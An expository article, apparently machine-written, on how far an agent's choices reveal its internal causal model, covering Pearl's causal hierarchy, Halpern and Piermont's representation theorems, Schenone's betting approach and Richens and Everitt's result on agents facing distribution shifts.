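# How far an agent's choices determine its internal causal model

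## Causal models, expected utility and what it means to identify a model

An agent that chooses actions for their results, whether a person, a firm or a piece of software, needs some picture of what causes what. A precise statement of that picture is the agent's causal model. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked whether an observer can work out an agent's causal model from its choices alone, and a small example shows why this is hard. Ada and Ben sit at identical panels, and both believe that a power supply feeds a lamp. Ada believes that the supply also feeds an indicator light. Ben believes that the indicator has its own battery and that a sensor turns the supply on when the indicator shines. Each wants only to light the lamp and has a button that turns the supply on, so both press it, and an observer who sees only this can't tell that their models differ. An offer to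 force the indicator on would reveal the difference, because Ben would expect that to light the lamp and Ada wouldn't. The question is how much an observer has to see to tell such agents apart, and how widely two agents' models can differ while the agents still make the same choices.

### The parts of a causal model

Most of this literature uses a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Its central object is the structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables, an equation giving each variable's value from its causes, and a probability distribution over the outside factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, call the outside factors exogenous variables, whose values the model takes as given. The other variables are endogenous, meaning that the equations determine their values.

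Ada's model of the panel has three exogenous variables, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the mains is live (M), whether the lamp's bulb is sound (B) and whether the indicator's bulb is sound (K). She thinks them independent, with probabilities of 50, 90 and 90 per cent. Her equations for the supply (S), the lamp (L) and the indicator (I) are:

- S = M
- L = S × B
- I = S × K

A context is one setting of all the exogenous variables. Ada's model has eight contexts. The one with live mains, a working lamp bulb and a blown indicator bulb has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 4.5 per cent. Researchers usually assume that the equations contain no loops, so that each context yields exactly one value for every variable.

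A causal graph shows which variables directly cause which, without the equations or the probabilities. Ada's graph has arrows from the supply to both the lamp and the indicator. Ben's has arrows from the indicator to the supply and from the supply to the lamp. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use causal Bayesian networks, which have more detail than the graph but less than the equations. A causal Bayesian network adds to the graph a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. It would include the 90 per cent probability that the lamp lights when the supply is on, but nothing about bulbs.

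An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding its usual equation. Pearl writes this as do(X = x). To work out do(I = 1) in Ada's model, we replace the equation I = S × K with I = 1 and leave the other equations and the probabilities unchanged. The indicator doesn't appear in the lamp's equation, so the intervention doesn't affect the lamp.

A counterfactual states what would have happened in the same context had something been different. Suppose the mains is dead and both bulbs are sound, so both lights are dark. If we keep that context, override the supply with S = 1 and solve the equations again, the lamp comes on, so it would have been lit had the supply been on. In a context where the lamp's bulb is blown, it would have stayed dark.

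Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, also need the wider notion of a shift, which is a change in how the environment produces some of its variables. A shift can change an equation or the probabilities of the outside factors that enter it. Switching to a cheaper brand of bulb that works only 60 per cent of the time is a shift on the lamp. Smashing the lamp, do(L = 0), is also a shift, though a cruder one.

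### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) divides causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Ada's model gives an answer at each level.

Association is what somebody can learn by watching Ada's panel without touching it. The lamp is lit 45 per cent of the time overall, and 90 per cent of the time when the indicator is lit. Intervention means changing something on the panel. If somebody forces the indicator on, the chance that the lamp is lit is 45 per cent again, because the indicator is a sign that the supply is on but has no effect on it. An example of a counterfactual question is whether, given that both lights are dark, the lamp would have been lit had the supply been on. Both lights are dark in 50.5 per cent of cases, because the supply is off in 50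 per cent and in another 0.5 per cent it is on but both bulbs have blown. The lamp would have lit in the cases where the supply is off and the lamp's bulb works, which make up 45 per cent of all cases. Dividing 45 by 50.5 gives about 89 per cent. This is just below the 90 per cent that do(S = 1) gives without that observation, because a dark panel is slight evidence of a blown bulb.

A causal model determines the answers at every level, but the answers at one level may not determine those at the next. Suppose Ben believes that the indicator is lit 45 per cent of the time, that a lit indicator always starts the supply, that the supply also starts by itself in one out of eleven cases when the indicator is dark, and that the lamp's bulb is sound 90 per cent of the time. Every combination of supply, lamp and indicator then has the same frequency in Ben's model as in Ada's. Yet Ben puts the chance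 of a lit lamp under do(I = 1) at 90 per cent, while Ada puts it at 45.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that this is the normal situation. If a structural causal model is picked at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability is zero that the facts on one level settle all the facts on the level above. The gap between association and intervention has no exceptions, since every model has a rival with the same observed frequencies but different effects of interventions. One way to build the rival is to let a single outside factor drive all the variables, with no variable affecting another. The gap between intervention and counterfactual does have exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives the simplest, a fully deterministic model, in which experiments settle what would have happened. Outside such special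 cases, two models can agree on every intervention and still disagree on a counterfactual.

The theorem allows lower-level information to settle some higher-level questions, and it applies to an observer who brings no assumptions. Somebody who already knows that the panel has Ada's graph, with no hidden common causes, can use the observed frequencies alone to calculate the effect of forcing the indicator. But the frequencies can't supply that knowledge.

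The three levels can also lead to different conclusions, as in a drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues. Among patients who took the drug, 74 per cent survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not. Forcing the drug on everybody would give 25 per cent survival, and withholding it from everybody 40 per cent. So the drug looks helpful in observational data but harmful in an experiment. At the counterfactual level, only about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while roughly 90 per cent of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it, so the physicians had been choosing well whom to treat.

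### An agent that acts on its model

An expected-utility maximiser attaches a number, the utility, to every outcome and picks the action whose utility is highest on average, using its own probabilities for the average. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, take the average over contexts. In slightly simplified notation, the expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ_c P(c) · u(x(a, c))

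Here c ranges over contexts, P(c) is the probability the agent assigns to c, x(a, c) is the setting of all the variables given by the agent's equations when it takes action a in context c, and u is the utility of that setting.

A lit lamp is worth 1 and a dark one 0. Pressing the button is do(S = 1), which in Ada's model lights the lamp in every context with a working bulb, so its expected utility is 0.9. Leaving the panel alone gives 0.45. Ben's model gives the same two numbers, so both agents prefer pressing by the same margin. Forcing the indicator on has an expected utility of 0.9 for Ben but 0.45 for Ada, the same as doing nothing, so only Ben would give up something of value for the chance to do it.

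The formula evaluates an action a by the effects of intervening to do a, whereas a rival school, evidential decision theory, uses the association between a and outcomes, measured by how good the outcomes are among those who do a. The two can disagree badly. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic where physicians reserve one treatment for older patients, none of whom recover. The treatment has a recovery rate of zero in the clinic's records, but it would cure 40 per cent of patients if everyone received it, which is more than the alternative achieves.

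A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it observes, such as "press the button if the indicator is dark, otherwise leave it". An expected-utility maximiser picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its model. Regret is the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best policy. For example, somebody who never touches the panel has a regret of 0.45.

All these averages use the agent's own model, which may be wrong. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often call their probabilities subjective without writing down how they differ from the objective ones, and gives the agent's model its own symbol. Bellot and colleagues do the same, and they call an agent grounded when its beliefs about the effects of its own decisions match the frequencies observed in the environment. If the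 panel is wired as Ada believes and her probabilities are correct, she is grounded. Ben isn't, because he expects pressing the button to leave the indicator unchanged, when in fact the indicator usually comes on too. As long as he cares only about the lamp, this mistake doesn't make his choices any worse, so it can't be detected from them.

The idea that an agent has one coherent causal model is an assumption, and it seems to be partly right for people. The survey *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a test by Ambuehl and Huang, who asked subjects for their beliefs about the effects of interventions and checked whether any causal graph fitted the answers. Causal graphs explained some of the variation in the answers, but a substantial part remained unexplained.

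### What an observer can hope to recover

The compatible set contains every causal model that fits the observed behaviour under the stated assumptions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls it the identified set, following the usage in econometrics. If the set has only one member, the model is identified. If the evidence and assumptions narrow the possibilities but leave more than one model, the model is partially identified. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) has a separate category for evidence that does not narrow the possibilities at all.

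More data of the same kind, such as watching Ada press the button a million times, would not narrow the compatible set. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical theory, which deals with the limits of a finite sample, from identification, which deals with the difficulties that persist when the sample grows without bound. Manski also does not accept the usual solution of picking the simplest model that fits, since he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

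The same vocabulary applies to a single number. Suppose the observer knows only how often Ada expects each combination of supply, lamp and indicator, and wants to know her probability that the lamp is lit under do(I = 1). The indicator is lit anyway in 45 per cent of cases. Forcing it on changes nothing in those cases, and the lamp is lit in nine tenths of them, or 40.5 per cent of all cases. In the other 55 per cent, the lamp might always or never be lit when the indicator is forced on, so Ada's probability lies between 40.5 and 95.5 per cent. If the observer also learns that Ada is indifferent between forcing the indicator on and leaving the panel alone, her probability must be exactly 45 per cent, because that is how often she expects the lamp to be lit if the panel is left alone.

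This last step works only because the observer knows what Ada wants. Levine points out that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of model and goal. Some theorems assume the utility is known, while others, following Savage's representation theorem, derive both the utility and the probabilities from choices.

Fixing the number still doesn't determine Ada's graph. If she thought that a lit indicator helped the lamp in some contexts and hindered it equally often in others, she would be just as indifferent. So it matters whether the observer wants to identify the graph, the equations, the probabilities over contexts, or only the answers to particular causal questions, because an observer can identify some of these without the others. For example, Ada and Ben have different graphs but expect the button to have the same effect on the lamp.

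It also matters what the observer has seen. The possibilities run from very little to far more than anybody could collect:

- One choice, such as a single press of the button. Nearly any model in which the supply feeds the lamp will fit.
- A policy in one environment, together with what follows from each decision. Bellot and colleagues start here, and their target is the answer to a particular question: which decisions the agent would prefer after a shift.
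- The frequencies with which an agent chooses each action after learning from a body of data. Ellis and Thysen (2021), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, start here and look for the graph through which the agent reads the data.
- Policies under many shifts, where the agent knows each time what has changed. From these Richens and Everitt aim to recover the graph and the probabilities attached to it.
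- A complete preference ranking of interventions, which Halpern and Piermont use to recover the equations.

The four views in the sections that follow start from different items on this list, so a theorem that identifies the model and a theorem that leaves a range of models can both be correct. The complete ranking requires by far the most observation. Ada's panel has 27 plain interventions, since each of the three endogenous variables can be forced on, forced off or left alone. Halpern and Piermont also let the agent rank conditional interventions, such as "if the mains is dead, force the lamp on". The panel's six variables have 64 full settings, and a conditional action may assign any of the 27 interventions to each setting, so Ada would have to rank more than 10^91 distinct actions.

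## The view that preferences between interventions reveal the model

Ada and Ben both press the button, but only Ben would pay to force the indicator on. Halpern and Piermont consider the extreme case of telling agents apart this way, in which the observer knows how the agent ranks every intervention, including interventions that depend on the circumstances. They ask when such a ranking fits some structural causal model, and when it fits only one.

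### Actions and rankings

The simplest actions are do-operations that set any number of endogenous variables, or none. No action can set an exogenous variable. More complicated actions have the form "if test then A else B", where the test is any statement about the values of the variables, including the exogenous ones, and A and B are themselves actions. The agent carries out the test before intervening, so "if the lamp is dark, force the supply on" depends on whether the lamp is dark before anybody touches the panel.

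Halpern and Piermont illustrate such actions with the US Federal Reserve in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, the version of their work presented at a conference in November 2024. In their toy economy, a high interest rate keeps inflation low, but it also keeps employment low unless growth is fast. The Fed gains 2 from high employment and loses 1 from high inflation. A high rate is therefore worth 2 if growth is fast and 0 if it is slow, while a low rate is worth 1 either way. If the Fed thinks fast growth has probability p, a high rate is worth 2p on average, so the Fed prefers it to a low rate when p is above one half. The conditional action "if growth is fast, set a high rate, otherwise set a low one" is worth 1 + p on average, which is more than either fixed rate unless the Fed is certain about growth.

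The example derives a ranking from a model, while the theorems work from a ranking back to a model. A ranking has a representation if there is a causal model, a probability over contexts and a utility over full settings of the variables such that the agent ranks intervention A at least as high as intervention B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. The observer does not know the model, the probability or the utility at the start.

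### How an indifference reveals an effect

Consider the full setting in which the mains is live, both bulbs are sound, and the supply, lamp and indicator are all on. Call it *a*, and offer Ada two actions:

- if *a*, switch the supply off
- if *a*, switch the supply off and also force the lamp off

She is indifferent, because she expects the lamp to go out anyway. If the second action forced the lamp on instead, she would prefer it. So the observer can infer that Ada thinks switching off the supply in *a* makes the lamp dark. In general, Halpern and Piermont take the agent to believe that do(Y = y) results in Z = z in the full setting *a* when

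if *a* then do(Y = y, Z = z) ~ if *a* then do(Y = y)

where ~ stands for indifference. The observer doesn't need to know what Ada wants. If she hated light, she would still be indifferent to the redundant step, and she would still care about the other one.

Indifference can also reveal what the agent thinks never happens. A full setting is null if the agent is indifferent between all actions that depend on it. Ada doesn't care what anybody would do "if the mains is live, the bulbs are sound, the supply is on and the lamp is dark", because she thinks this can't occur.

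But the agent might also be indifferent to setting Z because it doesn't care about Z. This doesn't affect whether a representation exists, but it matters a great deal for whether there is only one.

### The five axioms

Halpern and Piermont take the first axiom, cancellation, from earlier work by Blume, Easley and Halpern. It applies to two lists of actions that have the same length and, in every full setting, prescribe the same interventions the same number of times. If the agent ranks every action on one list at least as high as its counterpart on the other, the agent can't rank any of them strictly higher. For example, one list might contain "force the lamp on if the mains is dead" and "force the lamp on if the mains is live", and the other "force the lamp on" and "do nothing". If Ada prefers forcing the lamp on only when the mains is dead to forcing it on in every case, she must prefer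 doing nothing to forcing it on only when the mains is live. Cancellation excludes circular rankings and rankings that depend on an action's wording.

The model uniqueness axiom allows at most one non-null full setting in each context. Suppose Ada thought the supply might have a backup battery, but the variables didn't include the battery. When the mains is dead, she would consider both a lit lamp and a dark lamp possible, and she would care about actions that depend on either. More than one full setting would then be non-null, which the axiom excludes.

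Definiteness requires that, after any intervention, every other variable has at least one value that the agent is indifferent to somebody setting. This excludes uncertainty about the effects of an intervention. It also excludes agents who mind the effort of intervening, so the theory treats interventions as effortless. If each extra adjustment takes Ada a little effort, then switching the supply off and forcing the lamp off is slightly worse for her than just switching the supply off. Forcing the lamp on instead might be better or worse than just switching the supply off, but it would be equally good only by coincidence.

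Under centeredness, setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else. An agent violates this condition if she thinks forcing an already lit indicator to stay lit would dim the lamp.

The last axiom, recursivity, forbids circles of effects. Ada can't believe that the supply affects the lamp and the lamp affects the supply, even if these effects occur in different contexts. This rules out feedback, unless the analyst splits a variable into separate variables for different times.

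### The two theorems and the idea of the proof

The first theorem is that a ranking satisfies the five axioms if and only if it has a representation. An observer could therefore find out, in principle, that no causal model explains an agent's preferences.

To get a unique model, Halpern and Piermont strengthen definiteness. Strong definiteness requires that, in every non-null context (one that matters to the agent) and after any intervention, each other variable has exactly one value it could be set to without the agent minding. Their second theorem is that the ranking identifies the model in all non-null contexts if and only if strong definiteness holds. Identifying the model means that any two representations agree, in each of those contexts, about the result of every intervention, which fixes the equations as well as the graph. The ranking doesn't fix the probabilities over contexts, because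 the utility may vary with the context. The axioms and both theorems are the same in the conference version as in the earlier text.

The proof uses an older account of counterfactuals, developed by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On that account, "if the supply were off, the lamp would be dark" is true when the lamp is dark in the closest possible world where the supply is off. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, had already proved a representation theorem for agents who reason like this. Their agents can also rank vaguer actions, such as "make at least one light come on". A selection function determines what such an action would do by picking the closest world where the statement describing it is true.

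Halpern and Piermont construct a suitable notion of closeness from the agent's preferences, in five steps:

1. Put the variables in an order in which none affects an earlier one, with the exogenous variables first. Recursivity guarantees that such an order exists.
2. For each full setting *a*, rank the full settings by how close they are to *a*. The longer a setting agrees with *a* along the order, the closer it is. If two settings first depart from *a* at the same variable, go to the first variable on which they differ from each other, and count as closer the one whose value matches the effect that the agent's indifferences reveal. If both values match, a fixed rule breaks the tie.
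3. Show that the agent is indifferent between making an intervention in *a* and setting every endogenous variable directly to its value in the closest full setting where the intervention's target values hold.
4. Apply Bjorndahl and Halpern's theorem, which needs only this indifference and cancellation, to obtain a probability and a utility.
5. Convert the closest worlds into equations. The equation for the lamp, for example, gives the value that the lamp has in the closest world after somebody forces the variables before it in the order.

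Suppose everything on the panel is on. In this construction, the closest world with the supply off has both lights out, because Ada's indifferences (if she cares about both lights) show that she expects them to go out. If closeness meant changing as few variables as possible, both lights would still be on in that world.

### An agent who cares only about the lamp

The conference version gives an example of two models that preferences can't distinguish, but the example doesn't quite work. An exogenous variable U is 0 or 1, and an endogenous variable X is 0, 1 or 2. One model has the equation X = U, and the other has X = 2U. The agent is certain that U = 0. She likes X = 1 and X = 2 equally and prefers both to X = 0. The equations disagree only when U = 1, and the uniqueness theorem excludes contexts that the agent considers impossible. If she gave U = 1 some probability, the offer "if X =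 1, set X to 0" would distinguish the equations, because she would expect it to do harm under X = U and to have no effect under X = 2U.

The panel gives a better example. Cal agrees with Ada about everything except the indicator, which he thinks draws its power straight from the mains. His equation is I = M × K, whereas Ada's is I = S × K. Since both believe that S = M, they expect the same values for all the variables as long as nobody intervenes. They disagree about what happens to the indicator if somebody switches the supply to the opposite of its usual state:

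| Mains | Indicator's bulb | Indicator if nobody intervenes | After switching the supply, Ada | After switching the supply, Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| live | sound | lit | dark | lit |
| live | blown | dark | dark | dark |
| dead | sound | dark | lit | dark |
| dead | blown | dark | dark | dark |

If Ada and Cal both care only about the lamp, they rank all the actions identically, even though their graphs differ. Tests reveal what an agent believes about the indicator when nobody intervenes, since an offer such as "if the mains is live and the indicator is dark, force the lamp on" has value only if the agent thinks that combination occurs. But no test reveals how the agent thinks the indicator responds to the supply, because the agent carries out the test before intervening, and after that only the lamp matters.

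In each context, the indicator's response to the supply can take either of two values without affecting any preference, so with eight contexts there are 2^8 = 256 possible equations for the indicator, not just two. If the observer can't rule out that the lamp also affects the indicator, three responses are free in each context, and there are 2^24, or nearly 17 million, possible equations. In general, when an agent is indifferent between outcomes, its preferences don't reveal the equations that determine which of those outcomes occurs. A central bank that cares only about inflation and employment may have beliefs about how its policies affect hundreds of other variables, but its ranking of policies won't reveal its beliefs about any that affect neither.

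The gap comes partly from limiting the agent to one step. Consider the plan "switch the supply off, and then, if the indicator is lit, force the lamp on". Ada expects the indicator to be dark at that point, so for her the plan is worth no more than switching the supply off. Cal expects the indicator to be lit 45 per cent of the time, so he prefers the plan. He still doesn't care about the indicator itself, but whether he gets the lamp depends on it. Halpern and Piermont leave such plans to future work. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (2023), a follow-up by Bjorndahl and Halpern, has a representation theorem for sequences of actions in the closest-world framework. Its states must also record where an action would lead from starting points other than the actual one. The order in which somebody sets the supply and the indicator makes no difference in a causal model, but it can matter in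 a closest-world model, because after the first change the agent measures closeness from a different world.

Strong definiteness is a demanding condition, since the agent must care about each endogenous variable even when we force all the others. Ada would satisfy it if she valued the lamp at 1, the indicator at 0.1, and a running supply at −0.01, because all eight combinations of the three would then have different values.

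The "only if" half of the second theorem is too strong. Suppose Ada values the two lights as before but doesn't value the supply. Strong definiteness fails, because once somebody forces both lights she doesn't care whether the supply is on. The observer can still recover all her equations. Her preferences show that both lights respond to the supply, so by recursivity the supply can't respond to either light, and tests reveal its value in each context. Halpern and Piermont's argument for this half only proves the contrapositive of the other half. Strong definiteness is therefore sufficient for a unique model but not necessary. The variables likely to stay hidden are side effects like Cal's indicator, which lead to nothing the agent values.

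### Betting on the results of interventions

An observer could get around Cal's indifference by offering him a bet on the outcome. Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, has the agent choose a pair made up of an intervention, which fixes some of the variables, and a bet, which pays money depending on the others. One such pair combines switching the supply off with a ticket that pays a dollar if the indicator is lit. The ticket is worthless to Ada, but Cal, if he is neutral about risk, would pay up to 45 cents for it.

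Bets can also show the difference between what an agent infers when she learns a fact and what she expects if somebody brings it about. In an earlier version, Schenone describes a statistician, Alex, who bets on a Mr Kane's income. Alex will bet that he earns over $100,000 if he has a college degree, but not if he has only a high school degree. She still advises a politician against forcing everybody through college, because she thinks that ability leads to both degrees and earnings, and that a degree has no effect of its own.

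Schenone defines causes through such choices. One variable causes another if, with all the other variables held fixed by intervention, forcing the first one changes how the agent bets on the second. He assumes that after each intervention the agent maximises expected utility with definite probabilities, that every combination of values has some probability, and that interventions don't change how much she likes money. He also assumes that the list of variables is complete, with no missing common causes. There are then three axioms:

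- The causes never form a circle.
- The causes of a variable stay informative. Even after observing some of them and forcing others, the agent would pay a little to learn the rest.
- If neither of two variables causes the other, then learning one is no help in predicting the other once the agent knows the causes of both.

Under these assumptions, the axioms hold exactly when a causal graph represents the agent's preferences, and the graph is unique. A fourth axiom requires that only the values of a variable's causes matter, not whether somebody observed or forced them. If this axiom also holds, the agent's beliefs after each intervention are those that Pearl's do-operator gives. An agent who thinks a degree is worth less when it is forced on someone than when that person chooses it would violate the fourth axiom, but could still have a unique graph.

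As *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* puts the difference, Halpern and Piermont build on Pearl's machinery and Schenone on Savage's. The practical differences are considerable:

| | Halpern and Piermont | Schenone |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer knows | a ranking of interventions, many of them conditional | a ranking of pairs of interventions and bets |
| What the agent values | any feature of the outcome | money from the bets |
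| What the agent thinks possible | one outcome in each context | every combination of values |
| What the observer recovers | the equations, if strong definiteness holds | the graph, and the probabilities after each intervention |

If the list includes the mains and the bulbs, no agent could satisfy both theories, because one allows only one outcome per context and the other gives every combination some probability. Even on the short list of supply, lamp and indicator, Ada doesn't meet Schenone's conditions, because she is certain that the lamp can't be lit while the supply is off. To meet them, she would have to allow that a stray current might light it.

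Schenone's graph also contains less information than the equations. Suppose an agent thinks the indicator helps the lamp as often as it hinders it, and the list leaves out whatever determines which happens. Intervening on the indicator then won't change her bets on the lamp, so the graph will have no arrow from the indicator to the lamp. Halpern and Piermont's tests can detect the effect because they can isolate individual contexts.

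The bets depend on money, which also limits what they can reveal. If Ada wants the lamp lit for its own sake, her choice between two pairs reflects both that wish and her estimate of the payoff, and Schenone's set-up doesn't account for the wish. His decision maker is also an econometrician's statistical model, not a person whose thinking he wants to uncover, and his axioms are standards that such a model ought to meet.

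### What the observer has to know in advance

An observer can read off the equations from a small part of the ranking. For Ada's panel, the observer only has to compare actions that prescribe one intervention in one full setting and nothing otherwise. With 64 settings and 27 interventions, there are at most 1,728 such actions, out of more than 10^91 in total. The observer needs the rest of the ranking only to check cancellation, and can ignore it if they assume that the agent satisfies the axioms.

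The action may still be impossible. To carry out "if the lamp's bulb is blown, force the lamp on", somebody would have to know the state of a bulb that nobody has inspected and, if it is blown, make it light anyway. We can learn how Ada ranks such actions only by asking her, so the evidence is what she says rather than what she chooses. Schenone grants that his set-up may seem hard to test on people in a laboratory, though this doesn't matter for his purpose.

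The analyst also has to choose the right variables before starting. Suppose the analyst leaves out the lamp's bulb. Ada thinks that when the mains is live, the lamp is usually lit but sometimes dark, so there are two non-null full settings in one context, and she violates model uniqueness. She fails the test even though her causal model is coherent. A failed test could therefore result from the agent's preferences or from the analyst's choice of variables. Schenone recommends adding a variable for unknown influences, which works if the agent thinks about the problem in the same way.

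It is also not obvious which variables should count as exogenous. Halpern and Piermont point out that the interest rate is endogenous for the Fed, which sets it, but is probably best treated as exogenous for a company deciding whether to borrow.

### Agents who are unsure of their equations

The theorems leave Ada free to be unsure whether the mains is live, but not whether the indicator runs off the supply. Halpern and Piermont suggest turning the second kind of doubt into the first by adding an exogenous variable that acts as a switch. If the Fed doesn't know whether interest rates affect inflation, its equation can be

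inflation = 1 − (interest rate × U*)

where U* is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. They acknowledge that this may not suit applications in which the variables are fixed beforehand. It also makes the ranking stranger. Tests may refer to exogenous variables, so the Fed now has to rank "if interest rates affect inflation, raise them", and it can't carry that out without first settling the question that it is unsure about.

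Halpern and Piermont conjecture that dropping model uniqueness from the axioms would give a theorem for uncertain agents, but that theorem would cover only some of them. For example, an agent might give even odds to Ada's wiring and Cal's, and value the lamp at 1 and the indicator at 0.1. If everything is on and somebody switches off the supply, the indicator has an even chance of staying lit, which is worth 0.05 to her. Forcing it off would be worth 0 and forcing it on 0.1, so she isn't indifferent between leaving it alone and forcing it either way. She therefore violates definiteness, although she satisfies model uniqueness. A theorem for agents like her would have to weaken both axioms.

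In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study an agent who assigns probabilities to several causal models and learns from the results of her actions. They present the 2024 theorem as a foundation for this work because it shows how to elicit an agent's utility and current beliefs from behaviour. But the theorem covers only an agent who is certain of one model, or whose uncertainty the analyst has represented with extra variables.

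In each period the agent chooses an intervention and some variables to observe. The value of an action is its expected utility now plus the discounted value of what she might learn from it. She may therefore choose an intervention that she expects to turn out worse than another, because she could learn from it which model is right. An observer who assumed she chose it for its expected outcome would get her beliefs wrong.

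Halpern and colleagues also show that an agent can hold a false model forever. An imaginary tribe prays before dawn every day, believing that the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. They never skip a day, so they never see evidence against this belief. Somebody who only watched them couldn't tell whether they believed this or just liked praying. The tribe's ranking of hypothetical interventions might settle it, for example by showing how much they would mind a missed prayer if somebody else guaranteed the sunrise.

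In other cases an agent's ranking of interventions changes, so no single ranking fits all of its choices. Suppose a colonial governor offers a bounty for dead cobras because he expects a utility of −1 from it and −2 from doing nothing. The locals start breeding cobras, the snakes escape, and the resulting utility is −5. This result was impossible under his model, so he adopts another one and withdraws the bounty.

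Some agents' preferences never stabilise. Suppose a gambler can pull a left or a right lever and is sure that one wins 75 per cent of the time and the other 50, but doesn't know which is which. Both actually win half the time. If she kept pulling the right lever, she would conclude from the results that it was the worse one and switch. The same would then happen with the left lever, so she would go back and forth for ever. An observer who pooled her choices would find that she preferred each lever to the other. No causal model represents those preferences, even though she always maximises expected utility under her current beliefs.

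## The view that success in changed environments reveals the model

Halpern and Piermont's observer needs a complete ranking of interventions, many of which nobody could carry out. Richens and Everitt instead consider an agent that repeatedly makes one kind of decision while somebody alters its environment. They prove that if the agent chooses well after every alteration, an observer can reconstruct the environment's causal graph and probabilities from its choices. The argument relies on the agent's success, so it applies first of all to agents whose beliefs about the world are right, and what the method reveals about agents with false beliefs is a separate question.

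### The task and the shifts

Richens and Everitt describe the task with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with two extra variables, the agent's decision and its utility. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes before choosing. Suppose Ada no longer has a button. She sits in another room, can't see the panel, and earns 1 if she correctly guesses whether the lamp is lit. Her utility then has arrows into it from the lamp and from her guess.

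The observer knows the list of variables and the utility, but not the graph or the probabilities, and needs to see only the decision. The theorems also assume that the decision doesn't affect any environment variable that the utility depends on. This is true of guesses, forecasts and diagnoses, but not of Ada's original button. They further assume that no single policy is best whatever the probabilities are. If guessing "lit" always gave higher utility, Ada would always say "lit" and the observer would learn nothing from her guesses.

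The observer tells the agent about each shift, and the agent has to respond without further practice. Coping with unannounced shifts is harder, so it requires all the knowledge needed to cope with announced ones.

The shifts are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with some function of that value alone. Examples are forcing the lamp off, swapping lit and dark, and moving an object two metres to the left of wherever it would have been. "Turn the supply on whenever the indicator is lit" is not a local intervention, because it makes the supply depend on another variable, and it would create a loop if the supply already drives the indicator. Local interventions can't create loops, so an observer can describe any of them without knowing the graph. The observer can also mix them, for instance by announcing a 30 per cent chance that somebody will force the lamp off, and can hide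 things the agent normally sees.

### How a switch in the agent's choice reveals a probability

Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing a variable X, which is 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. It guesses 1, which shows only that it puts the probability above one half. The observer then announces that somebody will force X to 0 with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The probability that X = 1 falls to 0.8 × (1 − q). The agent keeps guessing 1 while q is small and switches when this product reaches one half, at q = 0.375. An observer who sees the switch can divide 0.5 by 1 − q, which is 0.625, to get the original probability of 0.8. If that probability had been 0.6, the agent would have switched at about q = 0.167.

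The same idea works for other decisions. Under the shift that interests the observer, let G be the unknown amount by which the agent's preferred decision beats an alternative. The observer then picks a second shift that fixes every variable at values for which the alternative is better, by an amount K. The observer can calculate K from the utility. If the second shift happens with probability q, the agent switches when

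(1 − q) · G = q · K

so G = K · q / (1 − q). In the example K is 1, and G is 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6, which is the difference between a 0.8 and a 0.2 chance of being right. (Richens and Everitt attach q to the unforced environment, so in their notation the switch comes at 0.625.)

The observer has to know the agent's utility to infer its probabilities from its choices. Suppose X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but a correct guess of 1 pays double. The agent switches at q = 1/3, and an observer who assumed equal payoffs would infer that X is 1 with probability 0.75.

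### From probabilities to a graph

Suppose the panel is wired as Ada believes. The observer announces that somebody will force the indicator on. Ada still puts the chance of a lit lamp at 45 per cent, so she guesses "dark". She switches to "lit" once there is also at least a 1 in 11 chance that somebody will force the lamp on. She switches at the same point if the observer announces that somebody will force the indicator off, so in her model the indicator has no effect on the lamp. Ben guesses "lit" when told the indicator will be forced on and "dark" when told it will be forced off, so in his model it does affect the lamp.

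Ben's guesses don't yet show whether the indicator affects the lamp directly. To find a variable's direct causes, the observer fixes all the others and checks which of them make a difference to it. When the supply is fixed, forcing the indicator on or off no longer changes Ben's guesses about the lamp, so his graph has no arrow from the indicator to the lamp.

The observer can then work backwards from the utility. Ben's guesses show that he thinks the lamp lights 90 per cent of the time when the supply is on and never when it is off. They also show that he expects the lamp to light 90 per cent of the time when somebody forces the indicator on, so he must think a lit indicator always starts the supply, although nobody has asked him to guess about it.

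Richens and Everitt's first theorem generalises this. For almost all causal influence diagrams that meet the two assumptions, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions identify the graph and the probabilities over the ancestors of the utility, meaning all the variables that affect it directly or through others. This method needs only the decision's response to interventions, whereas ordinary causal discovery measures the responses of many variables. The optimal policies are enough to answer every question about interventions on those ancestors, but they don't determine the equations, so this observer recovers less than Halpern and Piermont's does.

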